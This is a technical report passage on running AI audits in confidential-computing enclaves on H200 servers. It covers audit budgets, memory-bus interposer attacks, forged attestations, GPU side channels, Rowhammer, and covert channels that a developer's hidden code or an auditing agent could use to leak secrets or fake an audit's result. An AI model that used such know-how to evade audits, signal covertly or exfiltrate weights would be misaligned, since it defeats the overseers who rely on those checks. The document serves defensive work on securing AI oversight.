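A signed plan works when the parties know the questions in advance. *Auditor in a box* proposes that a human investigator with access to a company first find out which questions are worth asking, then turn each into a plan that the enclave runs repeatedly, perhaps outputting one bit a week. In the running example, the agent has to find the questions inside the enclave, so the most important ones aren't known when the parties sign.

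In an earlier demonstration by EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, and OpenMined, an evaluator searched a private training dataset of more than 200,000 documents for mentions of three biological agents. The evaluator wrote code against mock data, and EleutherAI, acting as the developer, reviewed the code before it ran. Before releasing a summary, EleutherAI also inspected the roughly 60 documents that the search flagged. In the search for the virus RSV, only 11% of the flagged documents were relevant, and the search missed 40% of the relevant ones. An investigating agent would try a better search after a result like this, but under that procedure a human would have to review each new attempt.

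Approving every possible sequence of tests beforehand is no easier. An agent that chooses among ten tests at each of 20 steps could follow 10^20 sequences, and a real agent has even more options because it writes each prompt from scratch.

Attestation doesn't fill the gap. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, notes that results on confidential H100s mainly concern the secrecy of the model's calculations. These results provide little evidence that an agent's tool calls are intact, recent or from the right source. A separate program inside the enclave therefore has to check every tool request, carry out the permitted ones and log each one. The parties can review this program line by line because it stays the same throughout the audit.

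### What the parties can fix in advance

The agent's code can be fixed before the session, when the enclave measures it, and the overseer can still keep it secret from the operator. ANSSI notes that a processor needs an unencrypted program to start, but this program can be minimal and load the rest of the code from encrypted storage.

The parties can also fix which tools the agent gets and set a quota for each. The agent might get 4,000 prompts, 400 captures of activations and no access to the internet. The rules should specify what each tool returns as well as what it does. In the two-VM layout, 400 captures of all 80 layers from 30,000-token conversations would send 11.8 terabytes to the agent, almost 16 times the size of the weights. A traffic limit high enough to allow this would not prevent the weights from being copied out. Returning probe scores instead would reduce each capture to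 at most a few numbers per token.

A time limit prevents an audit from running indefinitely, and it can also prevent a minor leak. The length of a session might reveal something about the tests or the model, so the enclave can hold the report until a fixed time instead of releasing it when the agent finishes.

The outgoing channel should have the strictest rule, because everything the agent has learned could pass through it. A 10-kilobyte report can carry at most 10 kilobytes of secrets, so stealing 750 gigabytes of weights would take 75 million reports. Smaller secrets are harder to protect, because a hidden system prompt or a description of the model's safeguards would easily fit in one report. A human could check the report before release, but a reviewer from the developer would learn about the tests, and one from the overseer would see any secrets in the report.

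A form with fixed fields avoids much of this problem. The agent might answer 40 yes-or-no questions and rate its confidence in each answer on an eight-point scale, which takes four bits per question, or 20 bytes in total. But the overseer would lose the explanations and quotations that make a finding persuasive. The enclave could release the form immediately and encrypt the full transcript with a key that can be used only with both parties' consent. They could then decrypt the relevant passage if they disagreed about a finding.

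### A budget for the running example

Suppose both models share the eight H200s in one VM, and the agent has 70 billion parameters at one byte each. One possible division of the memory is:

| Use | All eight GPUs | Each GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Audited model's weights | 750 GB | 93.75 GB |
| Agent's weights | 70 GB | 8.75 GB |
| Agent's cache | 32 GB | 4 GB |
| Working space for both programs | 56 GB | 7 GB |
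| Audited model's cache | 220 GB | 27.5 GB |

Captured activations don't appear in the table because vllm-lens moves them to the CPU's memory. The cache is large enough for a serious investigation. Vultr, a cloud company, ran GLM-5 on eight B200s and fit 691,392 tokens in 64.49 gibibytes of cache, apparently on each GPU. At that rate, about 100 kilobytes per token, 27.5 gigabytes would hold about 275,000 tokens, or nine conversations of 30,000 tokens. Better software could increase that capacity. Fixstars' *Optimizing Inference Performance for the Open-Weight LLM GLM-5.1* (2026) reports roughly tripling the cache capacity of an eight-H200 server, partly by changing how the GPUs divide the attention layers.

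For the time budget, we assume that the agent makes 4,000 queries one after another. Without an enclave, the model writes each 500-token answer in 10 seconds, and the agent takes 5 seconds to choose its next test. In confidential mode, the agent's work takes 10% longer, and the audited model slows by the percentages reported for GLM-5.1. Even before that slowdown, white-box answers take 3.5 times as long because of eager mode, as in the control runs on the other model.

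| Queries | Without an enclave | In the enclave | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 ordinary | 16.7 hours | 18.0 hours | 8% |
| 3,600 ordinary, 400 white-box | 19.5 hours | 22.0 hours | 13% |
| 4,000 white-box | 44.7 hours | 58.3 hours | 30% |

All three audits would finish within two and a half days, but approving the queries individually at the pace of OpenMined's 2024 pilot would take about 1,800 hours. The choice of white-box software affects the length of the audit more than the enclave does. Using hooks for every answer more than triples the length, while confidential mode adds at most 30%.

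Capturing activations in an extra pass after each answer could remove most of the white-box delay. If each pass took one second, 4,000 captures would add just over an hour to the 18-hour audit. But vLLM ordinarily fixes the choice between CUDA graphs and eager mode at startup, so someone would first have to modify it to switch between them during a session.

The estimate depends on the hardware and the serving software. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode raised the time per token by 118% for a single short request to Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with unpatched vLLM. If the speed without confidential mode were the same as before, that delay would make the 4,000 ordinary queries take about 30 hours instead of 18. The percentage for GLM-5.1 may understate the delay for a lone agent, since McCann-Sayles and Verma don't say how many requests ran at once.

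If the agent can pursue several lines of inquiry in parallel, there is much less waiting. Eight conversations of 30,000 tokens each fit in the cache, and each could handle 500 of the 4,000 queries. Even if every conversation ran at half its normal speed, the 18-hour audit would take about four and a half hours.

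## Physical attacks and forged attestations

The audit budgeted above would occupy the server for most of a day, and whoever holds the machine could open its case at any time. This risk is fairly small in ordinary cloud computing. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which proposes a way to tie enclaves to particular sites, argues that cloud companies have little reason to attack their own data centers because they have reputations to protect. A developer hosting the audit at its own site does have a reason to attack the machine, because it wants a good result. It is also the party best placed to do so, since it decides who enters the room and can practice for months on identical hardware.

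Some cryptocurrency networks already use enclaves in a similar way, letting anyone host one anywhere. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that chip makers built server enclaves for data centers and left physical security to the operator, while these networks adopted them to avoid trusting the operator. An audit at either party's own site has the same mismatch.

### Four attacks on the memory bus

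The GPUs in the running example keep the model in memory inside their sealed packages. The CPU's memory, which holds the confidential VM's programs and keys, sits in ordinary modules that plug into the motherboard. The CPU encrypts the data it sends there, but an attacker can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot to record or disturb the traffic. The attacker also needs control of the host's software, which an operator already has.

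Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment needed for a physical attack. Since September 2025, researchers have published four attacks that cost under $1,000 each.

| Attack | Hardware affected | Equipment | Access | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Data from protected memory |
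| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | An Intel attestation key; signing keys from a program on AMD |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | $159 in parts | One brief visit | Private memory of a TDX machine; a forged launch measurement |

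SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole VM. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive standards for memory modules. The H200 servers in the running example use DDR5, so the two attacks on DDR4 matter mainly as precedents. Researchers at KU Leuven built Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, and the university warns that data center maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. SecurityWeek reports that in WireTap, researchers took an attestation key from an SGX machine that had fully trusted status.

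TEE.fail extended the threat to current servers. Chuang and colleagues tested a fifth-generation Intel Xeon and an AMD Zen 5 processor, using second-hand instruments, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. On the Intel machine, observing one signing operation was enough to recover the key. A small SGX program holds that key in ordinary encrypted memory and signs both SGX and TDX quotes with it, so TDX depends on the key too. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6 as affected, which includes the Intel CPUs commonly sold with H200s.

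The result on AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside a confidential VM, but did not report extracting the processor's own attestation key. Even so, if the enclave in an audit used the stolen key to identify itself to the two parties, the operator could impersonate the enclave without forging an attestation.

Deterministic memory encryption made these attacks possible. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that current server enclaves produce the same ciphertext whenever the same data is stored at the same address under the same key. An observer can therefore recognize a repeated value without decrypting it. This works best on data with few possible values and would be a poor way to copy 750 gigabytes of weights. An attacker who wants the weights would do better to steal a small key and then request them.

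*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different gap, which is that the CPU encrypts its memory but doesn't check that what it reads back is current. The researchers built a device that drops chosen memory updates, so the CPU keeps using the old contents. On a TDX server, they switched a victim's VM into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and then restored what they had changed, so its attestation looked normal. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. TDX has a stronger, optional integrity mode that blocks this attack.

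The stronger mode doesn't block their other attack, in which an operator starts a VM with altered software and overwrites its launch measurement with that of the approved VM. The CPU then signs the false measurement with its genuine key. Since software inside a VM makes the later measurements, the altered VM could also record the hashes of the approved model and agent without loading either. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

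De Meulemeester and colleagues have published their board designs and firmware, which saves later attackers much of the research and assembly work that the $159 price excludes. A frontier developer or a government could easily afford any of these attacks.

### Why the makers will not fix them

Intel says in its announcement that TEE.fail does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both companies had responded to Battering RAM in the same way, according to SecurityWeek. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption through a microcode update, so the affected processors will remain vulnerable.

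Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that enclaves are meant to resist people with physical access. The makers can answer that they documented the exclusion of physical attacks long before these attacks appeared. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, goes further and calls treating the host as untrusted a bad idea. In Glaze's view, confidential computing exists to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive. The essay, written by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on enclaves, also concludes that trusting a data center's physical security is currently the most practical option.

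Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a customer of a well-guarded cloud, where guards can stop attacks that the chips cannot. It is much harder to accept in an audit at one party's own site, because that party is the most likely attacker and has physical access to the machines. Current hardware protects only against the operator's software.

### From one stolen key to a false machine

An operator could forge an attestation without touching the audited machine by buying a similar server and extracting its attestation key in private. With that key, the operator could sign a quote containing any measurements, including the hash of the approved audit software. TEE.fail demonstrated this by forging a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, which passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate". A strict minimum firmware version would not have prevented the forgery, because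 the extracted key belonged to a fully updated machine.

An attacker who can forge a CPU's attestation can also undermine trust in the GPU's. Chuang and colleagues combined a forged CPU quote with a genuine GPU report from another computer, which they presented as their own, without breaking NVIDIA's signature. Two applications built on Phala's dstack software, one of them a chat interface for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any enclave.

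The hash of the GPU reports in the CPU quote's free field, described earlier, stops an operator from pairing a genuine CPU quote with reports from GPUs that the CPU doesn't use. This protection fails if someone steals the CPU's key, because they can then forge a quote containing any hash. The GPU doesn't prevent this attack, since its report describes only the GPU and it opens an encrypted session with any driver that requests one. An operator could therefore attach eight real H200s in confidential mode to a VM with a forged CPU quote, collect valid reports from all of them and read the weights in the VM's memory.

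A related attack targets attested TLS, which ties an attestation to an encrypted internet connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, whose team tested seven ways of tying the two together. None prevented the attack, in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. Sakurai argues that against the better designs the attacker must first obtain a private key from the enclave or the processor, which normally takes a physical attack. If so, the security of the session key that the two parties compare depends on protecting the memory that holds its private half.

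Attackers do not always need hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older Milan processors, and XCA's *Mior* (2026) also used only software to forge AMD attestation reports.

### A faked audit and stolen weights

A false machine makes it possible to fake an audit or steal the model's weights. In a faked audit, the overseer believes that its agent examined the agreed model, but the machine ran a better-behaved substitute, altered the answers or fabricated the log. In a theft, the developer's key service accepts the machine as the approved enclave and sends it the key to the weights. With that short key, the attacker needs only a copy of the encrypted files, which the developer may have stored anywhere.

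| Where the server stands | Who can attack it | Faked audit | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's site | The developer | The overseer is at risk, and may also lose its tests | No new risk, since the developer already has them |
| Overseer's site | The overseer | The developer is at risk of a false finding | The developer is at risk |
| Third-party cloud | Cloud staff, or anyone who bribes or compels them | Either party is at risk if the other has help inside | The developer is at risk |

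Hosting the audit at the developer's site removes the risk of theft by physical attack on the server, but the developer could then forge the result. An overseer can repeat a suspicious audit elsewhere, but a careful forgery would not raise suspicion, and a government might allow the release of a dangerous model based on the forged result. Since developers will probably insist on using their own site or a cloud they trust, overseers should ask for physical safeguards in return.

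The cloud is a good compromise only if each party can verify that it is connected to a machine in the provider's data center. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that Google signs the firmware of its TDX machines but not a statement that a given machine is in one of its buildings. Someone could run the same published firmware on a machine at home, and its attestation quote would look like one from Google's data center. Microsoft's Azure provides a signature tied to its infrastructure, but makes the rest of the evidence harder to check. Google was reportedly working on a similar way to tie quotes to its infrastructure when the essay appeared.

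### Guards, seals and inspections

The major cloud companies guard their sites well. The essay lists armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centers. To attach an interposer there, an attacker would have to bring the equipment past these controls and work on a live server, probably with help from several people, any of whom might report it.

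Such guards keep strangers out, but De Meulemeester and colleagues name three ways around them: employees with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and legal orders to open the machine. Legal orders matter especially when the overseer is a government with power over the cloud company. Guards who work for the developer also don't protect others from the developer, so when the machine is at one party's site, the other party needs its own lock, camera or representative in the room.

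Seals and inspections can reveal an attack that guards failed to prevent. An interposer sits in a memory slot, so an inspector who opens the case has a fair chance of finding it. A modified memory module substituted in transit would be harder to recognize. Software detects these attacks poorly. TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory down, which an alert administrator might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. Inspections also have to cover the whole period, because an attacker could remove the interposer before the inspector arrives.

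Tamper-resistant chips exist in other markets. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, as reported in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. Versal is a different product line from AMD's server CPUs, so the announcement does not help an audit on H200s.

### Registers of known machines

Even if the audit server is sealed, an attacker can forge attestations with a key stolen from a different server. The verifier can reject these forgeries by accepting attestations only from particular machines. Each CPU has a unique identifier, and the maker's certificate ties the attestation key to it, so a thief who extracts a key from one machine cannot use it to pose as another. Chuang and colleagues recommend lists of approved CPUs for this reason, and several cryptocurrency networks adopted them after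 the attacks.

Sakurai compares several ways to vouch for a machine:

| Scheme | Who vouches | Processors | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A registered cloud company, with a key certified by AMD | AMD | Not clearly open to other organizations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel | Tied to Intel's identifiers and software |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organizations, by majority vote | Any with a listed identifier | Costly checks, including visits by witnesses |
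| TEE Anchor | Any organization | Intel, AMD and Arm | Depends on that organization's own physical security |

In TEE Anchor, Sakurai's own proposal, an organization signs a certificate that contains the CPU's identifier, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation. The check added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. *Proof of Cloud* proposes also requiring signed evidence from a separate security chip, physical or virtual, in the provider's server. Sakurai notes that this evidence takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce and has its own weaknesses. Neither delay matters in an audit that lasts hours, so the parties should choose between the two methods based on whom each requires them to trust.

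An owner's endorsement gives little assurance when the owner is the suspected attacker. In the running example, representatives of both sides could attend the server's installation, and each side could sign its own list of identifiers for the CPUs, eight GPUs and four switches. The parties could then seal the case and send their secrets only to the listed machine. Listing the GPUs would also have exposed the borrowed NVIDIA report in the TEE.fail demonstration.

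A register does not help if the operator attacks the registered machine itself. DDRop produces a false measurement under that machine's real key and identifier, and a key stolen before registration remains useful afterward. The register does narrow the problem from every server of that model in the world to a single room, which two organizations can reasonably watch for a few days.

### Revocation and better memory encryption

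Revoking a stolen key helps only after someone discovers the theft. A verifier can't tell a thief's signature from the enclave's, and a thief who wants to fake one important audit has good reason to keep the theft secret until then. Once the theft is discovered, the chip maker has to receive a report and update its revocation list, which can take time. Sakurai's design lets the organization that vouched for a machine withdraw its certificate immediately. On Intel servers, the owner can also reset the machine, which gives it a new identity for ownership endorsements and makes the old endorsements useless. The overseer should keep the identifiers from past audits so it can tell which results a later revocation puts in doubt.

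Better memory encryption would address the cause. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers changed the encryption on every write and checked for old data, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. Intel gave up those guarantees in the server versions to protect up to a terabyte. WireTap also suggests smaller changes, such as encrypting the signature inside the quote and speeding up the memory bus. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

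In October 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* that Intel will drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX. An SGX program currently signs TDX quotes, so Intel will presumably have to move the signing elsewhere. An overseer buying hardware for future audits should ask whether the new location keeps the signing key out of ordinary memory.

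### How long the signatures will hold

All of these defenses assume that nobody can forge a signature without its private key. Intel's TDX quotes use ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves, with the 256-bit curve P-256. AMD's attestation reports and NVIDIA's GPU reports use ECDSA with the larger P-384 curve. AMD's own certificates, which vouch for the key in each AMD chip, use RSA with 4,096-bit keys. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break both ECDSA and RSA, so the US government has standardized post-quantum replacements. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography to TDX. Chips already in service will be harder to convert, since an H200's identity depends on a key that NVIDIA fused into it.

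In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. It named no algorithms, so it doesn't show that anyone can forge an attestation or that ECDSA is safe. The statement gives an overseer no reason to discard past results, but an overseer setting up an audit program should ask its chip suppliers when they will switch to post-quantum signatures.

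If someone learned to forge ECDSA signatures, they could fake attestations from a machine that doesn't exist, without touching any hardware. They could also copy the identifiers of a registered server, so the register and the sealed room would no longer help a remote verifier. A signature only has to be secure until the verifier checks it, so a break in 2028 would not affect what an overseer correctly verified in 2026. But it would make the saved quotes useless as proof to anyone else, because a forger could have produced them later. The parties can guard against this now by signing the audit record with a post-quantum method and publishing its hash with a date.

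An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later if the encryption is broken. The developer should therefore use a post-quantum key exchange when it sends the key to the weights, which requires only a software change. The session between the VM and each H200 is harder to change because it depends on a Diffie-Hellman exchange with NVIDIA's firmware. An operator who recorded that link while the weights were loading might be able to read the weights years later, so the seals on the server should cover the GPU connections as well as the memory slots.

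## Software flaws and side channels

Seals and guards do little against an operator who attacks the enclave through software or watches it from outside. A software flaw is a mistake in firmware, a driver or the processor's design, and the maker can often fix it with an update. A side channel leaks information even when everything works as designed. The data stays encrypted, but its size, timing or the power needed to process it still reveals something. Updates rarely remove side channels completely, so the parties have to decide how much leakage they can accept and what they will give up to hide the rest.

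### Gaps between the CPU and the GPU

Of the six routes that Gu and colleagues traced between a confidential VM and an H100, five exposed some control information to the host:

| Route | What the operator can see | What the operator might change |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP, the GPU's control processor | Queue positions, and the type of some longer commands | The order of commands, or whether one repeats or goes missing |
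| Small memory transfers through the GSP | Rough size, from timing | Nothing found |
| Reports of GPU memory faults | That a fault occurred | Nothing found |
| Setup of memory shared by CPU and GPU | Queue positions and completion signals | Where the GPU looks for its next command, though it checks signatures |
| Wiping of freed GPU memory | The wiping commands | The signal that wiping has finished |

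The first gap is probably the most serious. The driver encrypts each command's contents but leaves the queue's headers readable and writable. An operator who edits the headers can't forge a command, but might make the GPU skip or repeat a real one. The timing gap is much smaller. Across 4,394 transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, which all took similar times.

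The researchers did not obtain any weights or prompts through these gaps. If the agent and the model share a GPU, a false signal that wiping has finished could cause the driver to give the agent memory that still holds the model's data.

Gu and colleagues concluded in a talk that confidential mode secures bulk data "but not always the context around it". They reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper includes no reply. They recommend encrypting the headers and making command times uniform, changes that only NVIDIA can make. In newer drivers, NVIDIA has already added separate keys for memory wiping, although the key meant for encryption was still unused. Gu and colleagues tested drivers from the 550 and 570 series, so later versions may behave differently.

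### Failures in the CPU's protection

An attacker who breaks into the confidential VM can read the keys, prompts and captured activations it holds. Gu and colleagues list a dozen studies that found weaknesses in AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. Exploiting most of the recently found weaknesses requires only control of the hypervisor, which the operator already has.

Two of the 2025 attacks exploit flaws in AMD's design. RMPocalypse corrupts the processor's table of which VM owns each memory page, so a malicious hypervisor can tamper with a VM or fake its attestation. In Heracles, the hypervisor moves a VM's encrypted pages and compares the resulting ciphertexts, which can reveal some of the memory's contents.

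Three other attacks monitor a VM as it runs. CounterSEVeillance (2025) reads the performance counters of AMD processors, which count events such as completed instructions. TELESCOPE (2026) uses a similar method against Intel TDX from a neighboring core. TDXploit (2025) found new ways to interrupt a TDX VM after almost every instruction and to observe its use of the processor's cache. Researchers had already bypassed Intel's built-in defense against such interruptions once, in 2024. Manufacturers can limit these side channels with updates, but new versions keep appearing.

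Side-channel attacks work best on short secrets that a program handles predictably, so the natural target is the key, perhaps only 32 bytes long, that decrypts the audited model's weights. The developer should therefore use an encryption library whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on the key. The software should erase the key from memory as soon as the weights have loaded.

### How a verifier rejects unpatched machines

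Chip makers give each security-critical component, such as the microcode or the security firmware, a security version number. They raise it when an update fixes a vulnerability. The processor includes these numbers in its attestation, and the verifier compares each one with a minimum:

accept only if v_i ≥ m_i for every component i

Here v_i is the version the machine reports and m_i is the lowest version the verifier accepts. After a maker fixes a flaw like RMPocalypse, the developer and the overseer can raise the minimum so that their key services refuse any machine without the update. A machine cannot pass this check by misreporting its version unless an attacker has extracted the secret behind its signing keys, as researchers did on AMD's Milan processors.

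The GPU driver needs a minimum version too, because an old driver can still match NVIDIA's list of accepted values for its version. For the eight H200s in the running example, the minimum should be at least driver 570, because the eight-GPU mode doesn't work with older drivers. The parties should normally require a much newer version.

Strict attestation rules can also reject genuine GPUs. NVIDIA can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel in a Hopper GPU, which changes the GPU's attestation measurements. Drivers older than 550.127.05 don't recognize the change, so a repaired GPU can fail the check. An overseer should ask for a driver update and a second attempt before accusing anyone of tampering.

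A version number does not indicate whether a product has unfixed flaws. It also stays the same when the maker decides an attack is outside the product's security goals, as Intel and AMD did with the memory-bus attacks.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Rowhammer is an attack that accesses rows of memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighboring rows flip. It had affected ordinary computer memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA GPU, the A6000 workstation card. The flipped bits made AI models less accurate. *GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer to alter page tables, which control the memory each program can use, so that an attacker could read and change other data on the GPU, such as a model's weights.

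Error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits, stopped both attacks. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) overcame ECC in *GPUThor* by producing far more flips, between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte with ECC off. With ECC on, their A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and they gained full control of the host computer.

According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA published a notice on August 21, 2026. That was almost four months after the researchers reported the attack. NVIDIA advises operators to combine ECC with strict limits on the host memory that a GPU can access, watch for memory errors, and use data-center products where they need more assurance, according to a summary by OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for US researchers. A driver update alone does not fully solve the problem.

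No public attack has succeeded against the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in data-center GPUs. All the successful attacks targeted workstation cards with GDDR6, a different kind of memory. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100, and Lin and colleagues found none on the HBM models they tested. EGI SVG, the security group of a European research computing network, tells its members that the A100, H100 and B200 are not affected, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The H200's memory has its own error correction, which can hide single flips from researchers but can still fail when several occur together. *GPUBreach* notes that an NVIDIA notice suggests Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

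A Rowhammer attacker has to run programs on the GPU. An operator outside the enclave cannot do that, but an investigating agent or a developer's hidden code might. A successful attack on the page tables could expose the weights, which are stored unencrypted in HBM. The safest rule is to forbid the agent from running its own GPU code. The measured software should also log memory errors, though Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

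### What the operator can watch

If the agent and the model run in one VM, almost nothing has to cross the network until the final report. With two VMs, the prompts and answers cross the network in encrypted packets. If the model sends each token as soon as it is ready, the packet's size reveals the token's approximate length. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that recovered response tokens from encrypted traffic this way. An agent needs the complete answer before it can choose its next test, so little is lost if the model's VM sends each answer as one padded message.

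The sizes of the transfers through the staging buffer between the CPU and the GPU may reveal the model's architecture if the software loads one weight matrix at a time. For example, a copy of 150,994,944 bytes would fit a matrix of 6,144 by 24,576 one-byte weights. Before GPUs had confidential modes, researchers reconstructed whole models by watching the CPU-GPU link and the memory bus. Encryption now hides the values of the weights, and copying them in equal blocks would also hide most of the matrix shapes.

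White-box tools also leak information through the size and timing of the copies they make. In the illustrative model from earlier, a 369-megabyte copy of one layer's activations suggests a conversation of about 30,000 tokens. A developer might also infer from a sudden series of such copies that the agent has found something worth examining.

Power use is harder to hide because the operator supplies the electricity. A meter can show when the GPUs are working. It might also distinguish prefill, which is heavy on arithmetic, from decode, which is limited mostly by memory bandwidth. The length of prefill would then indicate the length of the prompt, and the length of decode would indicate the length of the answer. Researchers have recovered secrets from the power use of CPUs and the electromagnetic signals of GPUs, but there is no clear public evidence of how much an operator could learn from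 an H200 in confidential mode.

Memory access patterns are a risk mainly on the CPU, where the hypervisor manages the VM's pages and can often tell which ones the VM is using. Song and colleagues cite an attack that recovered information about text from the caches of a computer running a language model locally. Keeping all the weights and word lookups on the GPUs would reduce this risk, because the operator can't follow accesses to HBM.

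### Contention between GPUs and between tenants

Two programs that share a component can slow each other down, and each can learn about the other from the delay. Two papers from late 2026 describe attacks that use this effect to spy on language models. Neither reports using confidential mode.

| | Song and colleagues, November 2026 | *PAGE404*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | RTX 6000 Ada, RTX PRO 5000 and RTX PRO 6000 | GH200, which joins an Arm CPU to a Hopper GPU |
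| Position of the attacker | On another GPU in the same server | On another partition of the same GPU |
| Shared component | The controller of the CPU's memory | Counters that track memory use, and the GPU driver |
| Length of the text | Correlation of 0.99 with the true output length under good conditions | Average error of 4.6 tokens in the total |
| Other inferences | Whether a model refused, with up to 95.5% balanced accuracy | Which of 20 language models was running, with 94% accuracy |
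| Deliberate signaling | 20 bits per second with almost no errors | 8,500 bits per second, or 15,500 with about 5% errors |

Song and colleagues timed their own GPU's reads from the CPU's memory, which slowed down when a model on another GPU wrote to many different pages of that memory. The attack needed requests at least a couple of seconds apart, and it failed to separate them properly in three of nine test runs. When models ended their answers naturally, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. The best result for refusals came from a model with half a billion parameters. The method could not detect refusals by Mistral-7B, because they were as long as its answers.

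The attack probably doesn't work against the running example, although an agent that asks one question at a time would give the attacker the gaps it needs. The attack requires a steady flow of more than about 2 gigabytes per second from the GPU to the CPU, and the models that leaked kept part of their weights in the CPU's memory. A standard vLLM server that moved only its cache to CPU memory did not leak. The signal also disappeared when transfers went through a staging buffer, which NVIDIA uses in its confidential modes for both Hopper and the B200. If direct device access replaces those buffers, someone should repeat the experiment.

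*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) exploited the GH200's automatic movement of frequently used data from the CPU's memory to the GPU's. The attacker and victim had separate partitions of one GPU but shared a driver. The attacker recognized models by how they affected the delay before data moved. Accuracy fell from 94% to 72% when the researchers trained the classifier at one cloud provider and tested it at another. The attacker also estimated text length, but that result rests on only 20 prompts to a model with 1 billion parameters.

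NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leakage is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. The researchers reply that the attack doesn't require sharing NVLink. The result doesn't apply directly to eight H200s in a confidential VM, because the VM has its own driver and doesn't share its GPUs. The closest parallel would be an agent and a model in separate containers inside that VM, since both would depend on the same driver.

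### How much a leak could carry

The deliberate signaling in both papers is a covert channel, which needs a cooperating program on the victim's side. In an audit, that program could be the developer's hidden inference code or the overseer's agent. A rule against network functions would not stop the program from signaling, because it does so by slowing other programs down. If the operator is the collaborator, the hidden code could instead signal by varying the timing of ordinary copies to the GPU.

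The table shows the published rates applied to the 18-hour, 4,000-query audit budgeted earlier, assuming that each answer's length reveals about six bits.

| Leak | Most it could reveal in the audit | Comparison with 750 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 20 known models is running | About 4 bits in total | Negligible |
| Whether each answer was a refusal | 500 bytes | Negligible |
| Length of each answer | 3 kilobytes | One part in 250 million |
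| Covert channel at 20 bits per second | 162 kilobytes | About 9,500 years to send everything |
| Covert channel at 15,500 bits per second | 126 megabytes | About 12 years to send everything |

These channels are far too slow to steal the weights directly. But the slowest covert channel could send a 32-byte key in 13 seconds, and 162 kilobytes is enough for a long system prompt or a large set of test questions.

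Even the 3 kilobytes of answer lengths could help a developer identify the audit's questions. The developer could run a public benchmark on its own copy of the model and compare the pattern of answer lengths with the audit's. A close match would suggest that the overseer had used that benchmark. If the questions were new and unpublished, the developer would have nothing to compare, so it would learn little about their subject.

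Almost every leak reveals that a test is running, so this table covers only the more valuable secrets:

| Leak | Weights | Architecture | Subject of a test | Evidence on confidential GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken CPU enclave | Yes, directly or through their key | Yes | Yes | Shown on the CPUs that these systems use |
| Exposed GPU queue headers | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Shown on one H100 |
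| Sizes of CPU–GPU transfers | No | Probably, while weights load | Lengths only | Visible by design |
| Packets between two VMs | No | No | Possibly, if answers arrive token by token | Visible by design |
| Power use | No | Perhaps the rough size | Perhaps lengths | No clear public test |
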